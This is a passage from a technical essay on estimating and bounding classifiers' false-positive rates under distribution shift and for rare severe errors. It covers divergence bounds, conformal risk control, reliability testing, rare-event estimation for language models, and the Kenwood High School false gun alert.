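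They prove that average confidence measures the distance between a detector's scores and its own decisions, and that no other set of labels is closer to the scores. A detector that confidently mistakes waves for ships is close to its own decisions, so the estimated error is small. This does not make every estimate too low. A timid detector that is always right with 60% confidence would have an estimated error rate of 40% and a true one of zero. But overconfidence is common after a shift, and a second result gives a case in which underestimation is certain. With two classes, it reduces to

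error rate ≥ |flag rate − base rate|

If a detector reports targets in 30% of places but only 10% contain one, at least 20% of its decisions are wrong, so an error rate of 2% estimated from its average confidence must be too low.

Their alternative replaces the detector's decisions with labels in the same proportions as in the old data. With two classes, this means labelling the highest-scoring cases as targets until their share equals the old base rate, labelling the rest as empty sea, and averaging the gap between score and label. A second version counts the gaps above a cut-off, which is set so that the share of gaps above it on the old data equals the known error rate there.

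Most recordings had low error rates, so Zang and colleagues grouped the comparisons by true error rate and gave each group equal weight. With two classes, estimates from average confidence were off by a mean of 32.2 percentage points and those from thresholded confidence by 27.1, compared with 3.8 and 2.2 for the two new methods. With five classes, the new methods' errors rose to 9.5 and 6.2 points. These figures are for the overall error rate and do not separate false alarms from missed targets.

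The large improvement depends on the base rate staying the same, which is plausible for radar recordings with the same buoys in view. Lipton and colleagues assume the reverse. For the January X-rays, a fixed base rate of 0.1% implies that at least 4.9% of patients were wrongly flagged, while label shift implies an FPR of 0.02%. These estimates differ by a factor of about 245, although both use the same unlabelled images. A radiologist could tell which is closer by checking ten of the flagged patients, since nearly all of them would have pneumonia under label shift and almost none would under a fixed base rate.

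## Bounding the rate when the data may shift by a stated amount

An operator who trusts neither the label-shift assumption nor a fixed base rate can instead assume a limit on how far the negative population has shifted, without assuming what kind of shift occurred. The operator can then compute the highest FPR that any shift within that limit could cause.

Let P(x) be how often input x occurs among the old negatives and Q(x) how often it occurs among the new ones. The tested FPR, p, is the share of P that the classifier flags, and the FPR in use, q, is the share of Q that it flags. The bounds below hold whether covariate shift or concept shift made Q differ from P.

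### Four measures of distance

| Distance | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | share of the old cases one would have to replace to get the new population | ½ × sum of abs(Q(x) − P(x)) |
| Maximum ratio | how many times as frequent any input has become | largest Q(x)/P(x) |
| Chi-squared divergence | average squared relative change in frequency | sum of (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x) |
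| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | average log ratio over the new cases | sum of Q(x) × ln(Q(x)/P(x)) |

The chi-squared divergence is also the variance of the importance weights from the previous section, so a value of 1 would halve the effective sample size.

If the maximum ratio is 10, no input is more than 10 times as frequent as before. The flagged inputs together are then at most 10 times as frequent, so q ≤ 10p.

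The other three distances are f-divergences, which *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) treats as a separate kind of limit from a cap on the ratio. An f-divergence is the sum of P(x) × f(Q(x)/P(x)), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Total variation uses f(t) = ½ abs(t − 1), chi-squared uses (t − 1)² and KL uses t ln t. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, rely on a useful property of these distances: merging inputs into groups never increases them. (Their chi-squared divergence has an extra factor of ½.) If a tester merges everything the classifier flags into one group and everything else into another, a limit ρ on the whole population implies

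p × f(q/p) + (1 − p) × f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ

The largest q that satisfies this inequality is the bound. For total variation, the left side simplifies to the difference between q and p. For chi-squared it is (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)), and for KL a computer has to search for the answer. With a tested rate of 0.1%, the results are:

| Distance | Limit | Highest possible FPR | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
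| Total variation | 0.05 | p + limit | 5.1% |
| Maximum ratio | 10 | limit × p | 1% |
| Chi-squared | 1 | p + √(limit × p(1 − p)) | 3.3% |
| KL | 0.05 | largest q with q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ limit | 2.3% |

Lowering any of these bounds requires a further assumption, because some shift within the stated limit raises the false-positive rate to that bound. Under the chi-squared limit, for example, the rate reaches its bound when every flagged input becomes 33 times as frequent and every other input becomes about 3% rarer.

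The four limits in the table describe shifts of different sizes, so the 1% doesn't make the ratio the best measure. A fairer comparison applies all four to the same shift. In the hospital example, medical messages rose from 1% to 50% of the negatives, and the classifier had flagged 7 of 10,000 old negatives. If medical messages look the same in both places, and so do the others, the distances and bounds are:

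| Distance | Size of the hospital shift | Highest possible FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.49 | 49% |
| Maximum ratio | 50 | 3.5% |
| Chi-squared | 24 | 13% |
| KL | 1.6 | 31% |

The ratio gives the exact worst case here. If all seven flagged messages had been medical, the FPR on medical messages would have been 7% and the hospital's rate 3.5%. Reweighting gave 1.03% because it also accounted for only two of the seven being medical.

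### Why small shifts swamp small rates

| Tested FPR | Total variation 0.05 | Maximum ratio 10 | Chi-squared 1 | KL 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 100% | 40% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.01% | 5.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

Replacing 5% of the population can raise the false-positive rate to at most 1.5 times its original value if the classifier errs on 10% of negatives, but could raise it to 51 times if the classifier errs on 0.1%. Reducing that 0.1% rate tenfold barely lowers the total variation bound and lowers the chi-squared bound only by a factor of about three, because these distances add up changes over the whole population, while a low false-positive rate depends on a tiny part of it.

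If an operator can tolerate the false-positive rate doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%, the total variation would have to stay below 0.001, the chi-squared divergence below about 0.001 and the KL divergence below 0.0004. A total variation of 0.001 corresponds to replacing one message in a thousand, and ordinary traffic probably changes by more than that between a weekday and a Sunday.

The choice between chi-squared and KL depends on how concentrated the shift might be. According to *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016), the squared penalty makes it hard for a worst-case shift to put large weights on a small part of the data, whereas the KL penalty tends to allow it. The table above shows the effect, with the chi-squared limit allowing the larger increase at a tested rate of 10% and the KL limit allowing the larger increase at 0.01%.

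A finite limit on the maximum ratio, the chi-squared divergence or the KL divergence also rules out anything wholly new, because all three are infinite if the new traffic contains a language that never occurred in the old traffic. A total variation limit of 0.05 would allow 5% of messages to be in the new language, and the bound assumes that the classifier flags every one. For detecting AI-written text, Liang and Li use a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far cases have to move instead of how much their frequencies change. Their bounds allow for increases in both the FPR and the share of missed AI texts under such a shift.

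### Adding the sampling error

The tested rate is an estimate. All four bounds increase with p, so the tester can replace the estimate with its upper confidence limit. For 10 false positives in 10,000 negatives, the one-sided 95% limit is 0.17%. Using this limit raises the four bounds to 5.2% for total variation, 1.7% for the ratio, 4.3% for chi-squared and 2.7% for KL.

That calculation assigns the whole 5% failure probability to the sample, which is right if the shift limit is purely an assumption. If the operator estimates the limit from data, that estimate can also be too low, so the 5% must be divided between the two risks. Suppose 200 of 400 harmless messages at the hospital are medical. An upper bound on the medical share that has a 2.5% chance of being too low is 55%, so the ratio could be as high as 55. For 7 false positives in 10,000 negatives, the upper bound at the same level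 is 0.144%. The combined bound is 55 × 0.144% = 7.9%, compared with 3.5% from the point estimates, and the probability that either part is too low is at most 5%.

The bound also depends on the formula used for sampling error. Liang and Li set a threshold that flags a share α of n sampled human texts and prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the true FPR is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) + 1/n of α. With 1,000 texts and 95% confidence, that margin is 4.4 percentage points, so a target of 1% guarantees only that the true FPR is at most 5.4%. At the same confidence level, a one-sided binomial bound for 10 flags in 1,000 texts, also a rate of 1%, is 1.7%. Liang and Li's margin is the same for every target rate, even though random variation shrinks as the rate approaches zero.

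### Conformal risk control

An operator who can still choose the threshold can choose one that comes with a guarantee on the false-positive rate. The simplest methods assume that the sampled cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, as with random draws from one population.

Conformal risk control chooses a setting so that the expected loss on the next case stays below a limit. For the FPR, the loss is 1 if the classifier flags a harmless message and 0 otherwise. The rule is to take the lowest threshold for which

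(flagged negatives in the sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 stands for the next message, whose loss is still unknown. With 10,000 negatives and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold may flag 9 of them. The next harmless message is equally likely to hold any rank among the 10,001 scores. The classifier flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/10,001.

The Neyman–Pearson threshold rule allows only 4 flags on the same sample because its guarantee is stronger. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the expectation in conformal risk control is over both the sample and the next case, so it averages over all the samples the tester might have drawn. For a single sample with 9 flags, the true FPR is above 0.1% with a probability of 46%. A guarantee on average may suit a company that recalibrates hundreds of classifiers and cares about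 their average FPR, but a regulator who has to approve one classifier would want the stricter rule. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a general way to improve conformal risk control, but it still assumes exchangeability.

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) applies risk control to language models that reason before they answer. The method stops the reasoning once the model's confidence passes a threshold, set to limit "false positives", in which the model stops with a wrong answer. The loss is averaged over all questions, not only those the model would get wrong. If the model would be wrong on 20% of questions, a limit of 5% still lets it stop confidently on a quarter of those it would get wrong.

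### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests:

1. List candidate thresholds before looking at the data.
2. For each one, take as the null hypothesis that its FPR is above the limit, and compute a p-value from the sampled negatives.
3. Correct for the number of tests, and keep every threshold whose null hypothesis the data reject.

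With probability 1 − δ, every threshold on the resulting list meets the limit, so the operator may pick whichever catches the most harmful messages.

A Bonferroni correction for 50 candidate thresholds would require p-values below 0.1%. With 10,000 negatives and a false-positive rate limit of 0.1%, a threshold would then pass only if it flagged at most one negative. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead recommend testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from most to least likely to pass, and stopping at the first failure. This needs no correction, so each threshold tested passes if it flags at most 4 of the 10,000 negatives, the same number the Neyman–Pearson rule allows.

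Learn then Test therefore adds nothing to the older rule for a single threshold, but it is useful when a system has several settings or several limits. For example, it could have certified a list of threshold combinations for Sharma and colleagues' input and output classifiers that meet all the caps on refusals at once, provided the conversations were drawn independently from the traffic in question.

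### What the weighted versions need

Cauchois and colleagues tested what happens when exchangeability fails. They built 95% prediction intervals on nine public datasets, then reweighted the test cases to make some inputs more common and others rarer. Even small changes often lowered coverage to well below 95%.

Under covariate shift, weighted conformal prediction repairs the guarantee by giving each old case its importance weight, as *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) recounts. The same change to conformal risk control turns the rule into

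(sum of w over flagged negatives + w of the new case) / (sum of w over all negatives + w of the new case) ≤ limit

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) weights cases in a similar way for systems that act only on selected predictions.

The new case's own weight can greatly increase the number of old negatives needed. At the hospital, a medical message has a weight of 50 and the weights of the 10,000 old negatives add up to 10,000. Even if the classifier flagged none of them, the left side would be 50/10,050, or about 0.5%. The operator would need about 50,000 old negatives to certify a limit of 0.1%, compared with 999 without a shift. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) reaches the same conclusion more generally. Its guarantee requires a cap on the ratio between the two populations, and large ratios may require larger samples.

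These calculations treat the weights as known, but Cauchois and colleagues consider them hard to estimate for inputs with many features. They also doubt that covariate shift is any more plausible than other kinds of change. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies estimated weights and concludes that a labelled audit is needed to find what "no unlabeled diagnostic can see".

Another approach drops the covariate shift assumption and accepts a weaker guarantee. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2024) reports a result by Barber and colleagues in which the tester fixes the weights in advance, for instance giving recent cases more. The probability of error then exceeds its limit by at most a weighted sum of total variation distances. Each distance measures how much the distribution of the data changes when the new case swaps places with an old one. If the limit is 0.1%,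 a sum of 0.01 would allow an error probability of up to 1.1%.

### Transferring a Neyman–Pearson limit

An operator with a few labelled cases from the new domain and many from the old one can try to combine them. Earlier theory on this problem, such as *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (2023), covered only shifts in the positives, which don't change a classifier's FPR. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) allows the negatives to shift as well. A classifier that meets the FPR limit in the old domain may then exceed it in the new one, and nobody knows in advance what limit to set in the old domain to meet the required limit in the new one.

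Their procedure estimates that correspondence by first keeping the classifiers that roughly meet the limit on the few new negatives and miss few new positives. It then finds the lowest FPR that any of these achieves on the old negatives, and discards those with a clearly higher FPR there. It chooses among the rest using the old positives, or the new positives if the two conflict.

Kalan and colleagues tested this on detecting heavy rain, with different locations as the old and new domains. They used 40 new cases of each class, between 50 and 950 old ones, and an FPR limit of 10%. When the old location was informative, the procedure kept the FPR close to the limit. Training on the new cases alone exceeded the limit by more and missed more heavy rain. When the old location was uninformative, the procedure did about as well as training on the new cases alone.

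"Close to the limit" is weaker than a guarantee, and the theorem behind the procedure requires far more data than the experiment had. Under the theorem, the FPR can exceed the limit by a margin proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of new negatives, and this margin must be small compared with the limit. Even ignoring the part that depends on model complexity, the theorem's constants imply at least 21,000 new negatives for a 10% limit at 95% confidence and over 200 million for a 0.1% limit. Such constants are usually pessimistic, but an operator with 200 million labelled negatives could measure the FPR directly.

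### Choosing the shift limit

The obvious guide is how far apart past environments were. If a fixed classifier has different FPRs in two environments, the inequality for flagged and unflagged cases gives a minimum for each distance. For the open Pangram detector, the FPR rose from an intended 1% on benchmark texts to 4.5% on English-only web pages and 28.5% on pages partly in English. If the benchmark rate was exactly 1%, the populations differed by at least these amounts:

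| Distance from the benchmark | English-only pages | Pages partly in English | Limit used above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.035 | 0.275 | 0.05 |
| Maximum ratio | 4.5 | 28.5 | 10 |
| Chi-squared | 0.12 | 7.6 | 1 |
| KL | 0.033 | 0.72 | 0.05 |

The limits used above cover the minimum distances to the English-only pages but are all too low for the mixed pages. An operator who had seen only English pages could easily have chosen limits that failed on the mixed ones. Some shift occurs even when people try to avoid it. Cauchois and colleagues cite researchers who rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks by following the original procedures and found error rates 50% to 100% higher. Even a careful copy of an environment may therefore need a ratio limit of about 2.

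Fomin could nearly always identify which dataset a prompt came from, which suggests that the total variation between whole inputs is close to 1 for many pairs of datasets. A limit of 1 allows any FPR, so Cauchois and colleagues compare only the distributions of a model's scores, which can differ far less than the distributions of whole inputs.

Cauchois and colleagues also propose a way to choose the limit from a single dataset, reasoning that future data could shift at least as much as parts of the present data differ from each other. The tester picks random directions in the input space, finds the slice of the data along each direction where the model does worst, and sets the limit high enough to cover most of those slices. The tester must also choose the minimum size of a slice. With 10 false positives in 10,000 negatives, a slice with 10% of the data contains one false positive on average,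 so chance would largely determine which slice looks worst. They call their approach well motivated "but still heuristic".

With data from many hospitals or phones, a tester can instead state a limit on how much the mix of environments may change. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) bounds the worst-case loss under such a limit. The bound's error margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of environments or the number of cases in each, whichever is smaller. Five datasets like Fomin's would therefore leave a very wide margin, however many prompts each contained.

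Differences between the old and new data are hardest to measure among the rare inputs that the classifier flags. Suppose one kind of security question makes up 0.01% of the old negatives and 1% of the new ones, and the classifier flags all of them. If the old FPR was 0.1%, the new one is about 1.1%. The total variation is only 0.01, the chi-squared divergence 0.98 and the KL divergence 0.036, all within the limits used above, but the ratio of new to old frequency for these questions is 100. A sample of 10,000 old negatives contains one such question on average, and none 37% of the time. The estimated ratio could be 33, 100 or infinite, depending on whether the sample contains three, one or none. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) proves a related result for worst-case losses, that the less a distance penalises very large ratios, the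 more slowly the estimates can improve with more data.

### Loose bounds or unverifiable limits

These bounds cover shifts nobody has thought of, and they can also be useful when the tested rate is very low. The share bound that kept group rates in Essex within the police guidance was also a ratio bound, because a group that makes up 1% of passers-by can become at most 100 times as frequent.

The objection to such a bound is that it is either too loose to use or depends on a number that nobody can check. At a tested rate of 0.1%, a total variation limit large enough to be credible gives a bound of several percent, and a limit small enough to give a useful bound is hard to defend. New unlabelled data can't be used to check the limit, because the limit applies to the new negatives, and the operator can't identify those without labels. The objection is strongest once the classifier is running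 in the new domain, because auditing its flags then gives a much tighter figure.

Before launch there are no flags, but the operator can avoid choosing a limit on the shift by calculating how large a shift the service can tolerate. If the tested rate is 0.01% and the service can tolerate 0.1%, the classifier stays within the tolerance as long as no kind of input becomes more than ten times as frequent. The corresponding limit on KL divergence is 0.0014. The tenfold limit is easier to judge because nobody has an intuition about a KL divergence of 0.0014, whereas a doctor could probably say whether questions about overdoses are more than ten times as common in a hospital as in a general chat service.

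## Rare and severe misclassifications

In a false-positive rate, a delayed email and a detention at gunpoint each count as one error. An operator whose classifier can lead to such a detention needs to know how often that happens, but these errors are usually far too rare for a test of 10,000 cases to reveal.

### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, drew guns on four Black teenagers outside Kenwood High School. A classifier from the company Omnilert, which scans the school district's camera footage for firearms, had flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who had a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

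| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's system sends an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a county police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first patrol officer arrives |

In their lawsuit, filed in November 2026, the students agree with the district that the alert was cancelled before the search, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* puts the cancellation after the search. The officials responsible for catching false positives caught this one within two minutes, but police still came.

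The lawsuit also alleges that the software gave the alert a confidence of 90% and that Omnilert's staff approved the image before forwarding it. No court has ruled on the allegations, but Omnilert told CBS News that someone had verified the image. The principal then passed the alert on without noticing that it had been cancelled. According to The Banner's summary of a report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, a person zooming in on the picture on a phone could easily overlook the text message cancelling the alert. Fifteen people received the alert and could have passed it on, and the Inspector General recommended reviewing that number.

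The Inspector General attributed the classifier's error to the position and angle of Allen's hand, while a company spokesperson attributed it to the lighting on the bag. The difference matters to a tester deciding which harmless scenes to collect. The Inspector General also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and doesn't take race into account. But facial recognition software can make more errors on one group without using race as an input, so only separate false-positive rates for each group could settle the question.

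The Banner reports that the system has sent thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* restates this as 99% of alerts being false positives. That figure is one minus the precision, while the FPR is tiny. If 7,000 cameras ran day and night for 18 months and produced 5,000 false alerts, each camera would average one false alert about every two years. If each second of footage counts as a decision, the FPR would be about 1 in 66 million, and staff would still receive nine false alerts a day.

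The rate of armed detentions is much less certain. If Kenwood was the only such detention in those 18 months, the 95% interval for the long-run average is 0.03 to 5.6 per 18 months, and the upper end is about 200 times the lower. Less serious harm also counts, such as another false gun alert listed in the AI Incident Database, at Parkville High, after which the school relocated students.

### Severity weights and a separate limit

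An operator can weight each false positive by the harm it does:

expected harm per harmless case = sum, over levels of severity, of (FPR at that level × harm from one such error)

The table compares two hypothetical classifiers, with the harm from a minor false positive set to 1.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Severe share of false positives | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
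| Severe FPR | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Harm per million cases if a severe error counts as 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Harm per million cases if a severe error counts as 100,000 | 11,000 | 50,500 |

Classifier B has half the FPR but five times the rate of severe errors. It does less harm overall only if one severe error does less harm than about 1,250 minor ones. People will disagree about exactly how harmful an armed detention is, but few would rate it below 1,250 delayed emails, so choosing between the classifiers doesn't require an exact figure.

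With a weighted total, a developer can still offset an increase in severe errors by reducing minor ones. The operator can prevent this by setting a separate limit for severe errors, for example 0.1% for all false positives and 1 in 10 million for severe ones. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a classifier meets the limit for severe errors takes about 30 million independent decisions without one.

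A messaging service that handles a million messages a day could collect 30 million in a month. Reviewers would need to read only the flagged messages, about 30,000 at an FPR of 0.1%. A hospital with 200 scans a day would need 411 years to collect 30 million scans. The Baltimore County cameras record 30 million seconds of footage in 71 minutes, but consecutive seconds from one camera show nearly the same scene, so the effective sample size would be a tiny fraction of 30 million.

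### What reliability engineers found

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies would cut the average wait to 114 years.

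Repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement does not save enough time. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to one program's failure rate as it fell over six bug fixes. Even if that trend continued, reaching the target would take 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the 1.14 million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. Many classifiers are like this, because a computer can process a year of stored scans overnight. Testers are then limited by the supply of independent cases with correct labels. Butler and Finelli also warned that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than running the program.

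Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far self-driving cars would have to be driven to measure their safety. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, it would have to observe 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. A test long enough to settle the question for injuries can therefore be far too short to settle it for deaths.

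*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is hard. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged a similar limit in 1993. A clean record is weak evidence of future reliability. If a tester initially considers every error rate between 0 and 1 equally likely and then sees n decisions without an error, the chance that the next n will also be error-free is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about one half when n is large.

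Requiring two classifiers to agree can reduce the testing needed to establish a very low FPR, provided their errors are independent. If each classifier flags none of 10,000 harmless cases, each one's FPR is bounded at 0.03%. With independent errors, both would flag the same harmless case at most about once in 11 million, and establishing this bound would take 99.97% less testing than measuring the joint rate directly. But if they share even 1% of their errors, the joint rate could be 3 in a million, and a sample of 10,000 would contain a shared error only 3% of the time.

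Butler and Finelli made the same objection to safety systems that take a vote among separately written programs. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Visokay and colleagues could check independence for their two detectors of AI-written text because the joint flag rate was as high as 0.3%. At a joint rate of 1 in 10 million, checking independence would take about as much data as testing the pair directly.

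### Conservative Bayesian inference

A developer usually knows more about a system than its test results show, such as how earlier versions performed or how many safeguards stand between a flag and a serious consequence. Bayesian statistics can use this knowledge, but it normally requires a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible error rate. Nobody can justify such a prior for error rates around 1 in 10 million. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial claim about the error rate and uses the worst case consistent with that claim.

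Suppose the developer can defend the claim that, with probability θ, the severe FPR is at most ε. The operator wants to know whether it is below a higher limit L. Among all the priors that agree with the claim, the least favourable puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε, where a good system looks as bad as the claim permits. It puts the rest just above L, where a bad system is most likely to pass. After n decisions without a severe error,

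confidence that the rate is at most L ≥ θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n)

For a limit of 1 in 10 million and a claimed rate of 1 in 100 million, the number of decisions needed for 95% confidence is:

| Prior confidence in the claim | Error-free decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 33 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 94% | 2.1 million |
| 95% | none |

With 50% prior confidence, the method needs slightly more data than the rule of three. It saves a lot of testing only for someone who is already nearly convinced, so people would dispute the evidence for the prior claim rather than the test. Someone who starts out 90% confident that a self-driving car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate would need 76 million test miles instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their fleet would still take about three and a half years to drive them.

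Another version assumes that, with probability θ, severe errors are impossible. If they are possible, the worst-case rate after n trials without one is about 1/n, because a much higher rate would probably have produced an error already and a much lower one would add little risk. If θ is 90% and the system has made a million decisions without a severe error, the chance of one on the next decision is at most about 4 in 100 million. The assumption might be defensible for a system that physically cannot call the police, but it is hard to defend for a neural network on its own, and a single severe false positive in real traffic would show that such errors are possible.

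The evidence for either claim has to be separate from the n test decisions, because otherwise the tester counts the same data twice. It also has to concern the domain of use. Ten years of good results in airports would not support a 90% claim about schools.

### Importance sampling in a simulator

Where real cases are too few, a tester may be able to simulate them and make the dangerous ones more common. Importance sampling is the inverse probability weighting from the audit of flagged cases, applied to cases that the tester generates:

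1. Choose a new distribution in which likely causes of failure are common.
2. Draw cases from it and run the classifier.
3. Give each error the weight P(x)/Q(x), where P is the frequency of the case in use and Q its frequency in the simulation.
4. Divide the sum of these weights by the number of simulated cases.

Suppose that in 1 of every 100,000 camera scenes someone holds a dark object at an angle near the hip, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of these scenes. They add 1 in 10 million to the FPR. A tester simulates 10,000 scenes, half of them of this kind, and finds 50 errors in that half. Each error is weighted by the real frequency of such scenes divided by their simulated frequency, 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimate is therefore 50 × 0.00002/10,000, which matches the true 1 in 10 million, with a standard error of about 14%. Random sampling would need 500 million scenes for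 the same precision.

The result depends on knowing that the frequency is 1 in 100,000. If it is actually 1 in 10,000, the true rate is ten times the estimate. The method can also miss other causes of failure. If one scene in a million contains a clarinet and the classifier flags half of those, clarinets contribute an FPR of 5 in 10 million, more than all the hip-level objects. The 5,000 ordinary scenes in the simulation have only a 0.5% chance of including a clarinet, so the tester would almost always report a sixth of the true rate, with the same 14% standard error.

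### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of commoner ones. If every severe error must first pass levels 1 to K, its probability is

P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × ... × P(level K, given level K − 1)

For a classifier, the levels can be rising scores, with the threshold as the last. A common version, adaptive multilevel splitting, works as follows:

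1. Draw a population of harmless cases and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that, say, the top 10% exceed it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until the population is back to its original size.
4. Change the copies at random, in a way that keeps the cases realistic and above the current level.
5. Repeat until the level reaches the threshold, and multiply the shares that survived.

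If 10% of cases survive each of seven stages, the estimated probability is 1 in 10 million. With 1,000 independent cases at each stage, the relative standard error would be about 25%. Random sampling would need about 160 million cases to match that. In practice the copies resemble each other, so the error is larger. The fourth step is the difficult one for text, because a random change can make a harmless message harmful, and the message should then no longer be counted in the FPR.

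The same product can also cover how people respond to a classifier. For a school gun detector, it might be the false-alert rate, times the share of false alerts that reviewers confirm, times the share of confirmed alerts that end with police drawing guns. A district could estimate each factor from far fewer cases than it would need to estimate the product directly. But at Kenwood, the reviewers cancelled the alert and it reached the police by another route. A calculation based on the official procedure would have given that route a probability of zero. Omnilert told TMZ that a cancelled alert has to stay cancelled (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). That is an assumption about people, and the district could test it with drills.

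### Extrapolating the tail of the scores

A tester who has scores but has seen no false positives can estimate the FPR by fitting a curve to the highest scores among the negatives and extending it past the threshold. Suppose that in a sample of a million harmless messages, 1 in 1,000 scores above 6 and 1 in 10,000 scores above 8, while the threshold is 14. If the share of messages above a given score keeps falling tenfold for every two points, the FPR is 1 in 10 million. If the scores instead follow a bell curve through the same two values, the FPR is 1 in 100 million.

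These curves are hard to distinguish using the sample, because the first predicts 10 messages above a score of 10 and the second predicts about 7. Both also miss failures that don't develop gradually. If one message in a million uses an unusual template that always scores 15, the true rate is at least 1 in a million, and the sample has a 37% chance of containing no such message.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared extrapolation with importance sampling where they could check the answers. They took three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial sources of text in which each token is drawn independently. For every model and source they picked 256 tokens that the model ranks first with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They established the true probabilities by running each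 model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed every method only 65,536 runs. (At 1 in a billion, even the large sample contains only about four occurrences, so the "true" values for the rarest tokens are rough.)

One importance sampling method samples tokens more often if they tend to raise the target token's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, guided by that score, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise it. The main extrapolation method splits each of the model's internal states into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

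Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. The comparison used a loss that penalises underestimates more heavily, giving 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. This loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A tester in practice would not have those probabilities. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure, and that search may be too hard.

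Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to that adjustment and propose a loss that stays finite at zero. They also object to the recombination step because uncorrelated parts need not be independent, and on rare events the resulting error is mainly overestimation. Their alternative applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal states. When over- and underestimates are about equally harmful, splitting beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates are much more harmful, as they are for an operator trying to stay below a limit on severe errors, recombination could do better because it errs on the high side. The splitting method also relies on a fitted model of the internal states, so any error in that fit affects its estimates.

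*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) forecasts the risk of harmful answers over up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested. The method estimates the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each test query, then extrapolates from how the largest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. The forecast assumes that the later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

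These methods transfer only partly to false positives. A program can check which token a model ranks first, but a false positive also requires the input to be harmless, and a person has to label real messages to establish that. Wu and Hilton's methods also need a formal description of the inputs, and the strings of independent tokens they used are much simpler than real traffic. A tester could use the methods to estimate the FPR on the output of a generator that produces only harmless messages, such as appointment reminders with random names and dates.

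### Kinds of case that never came up

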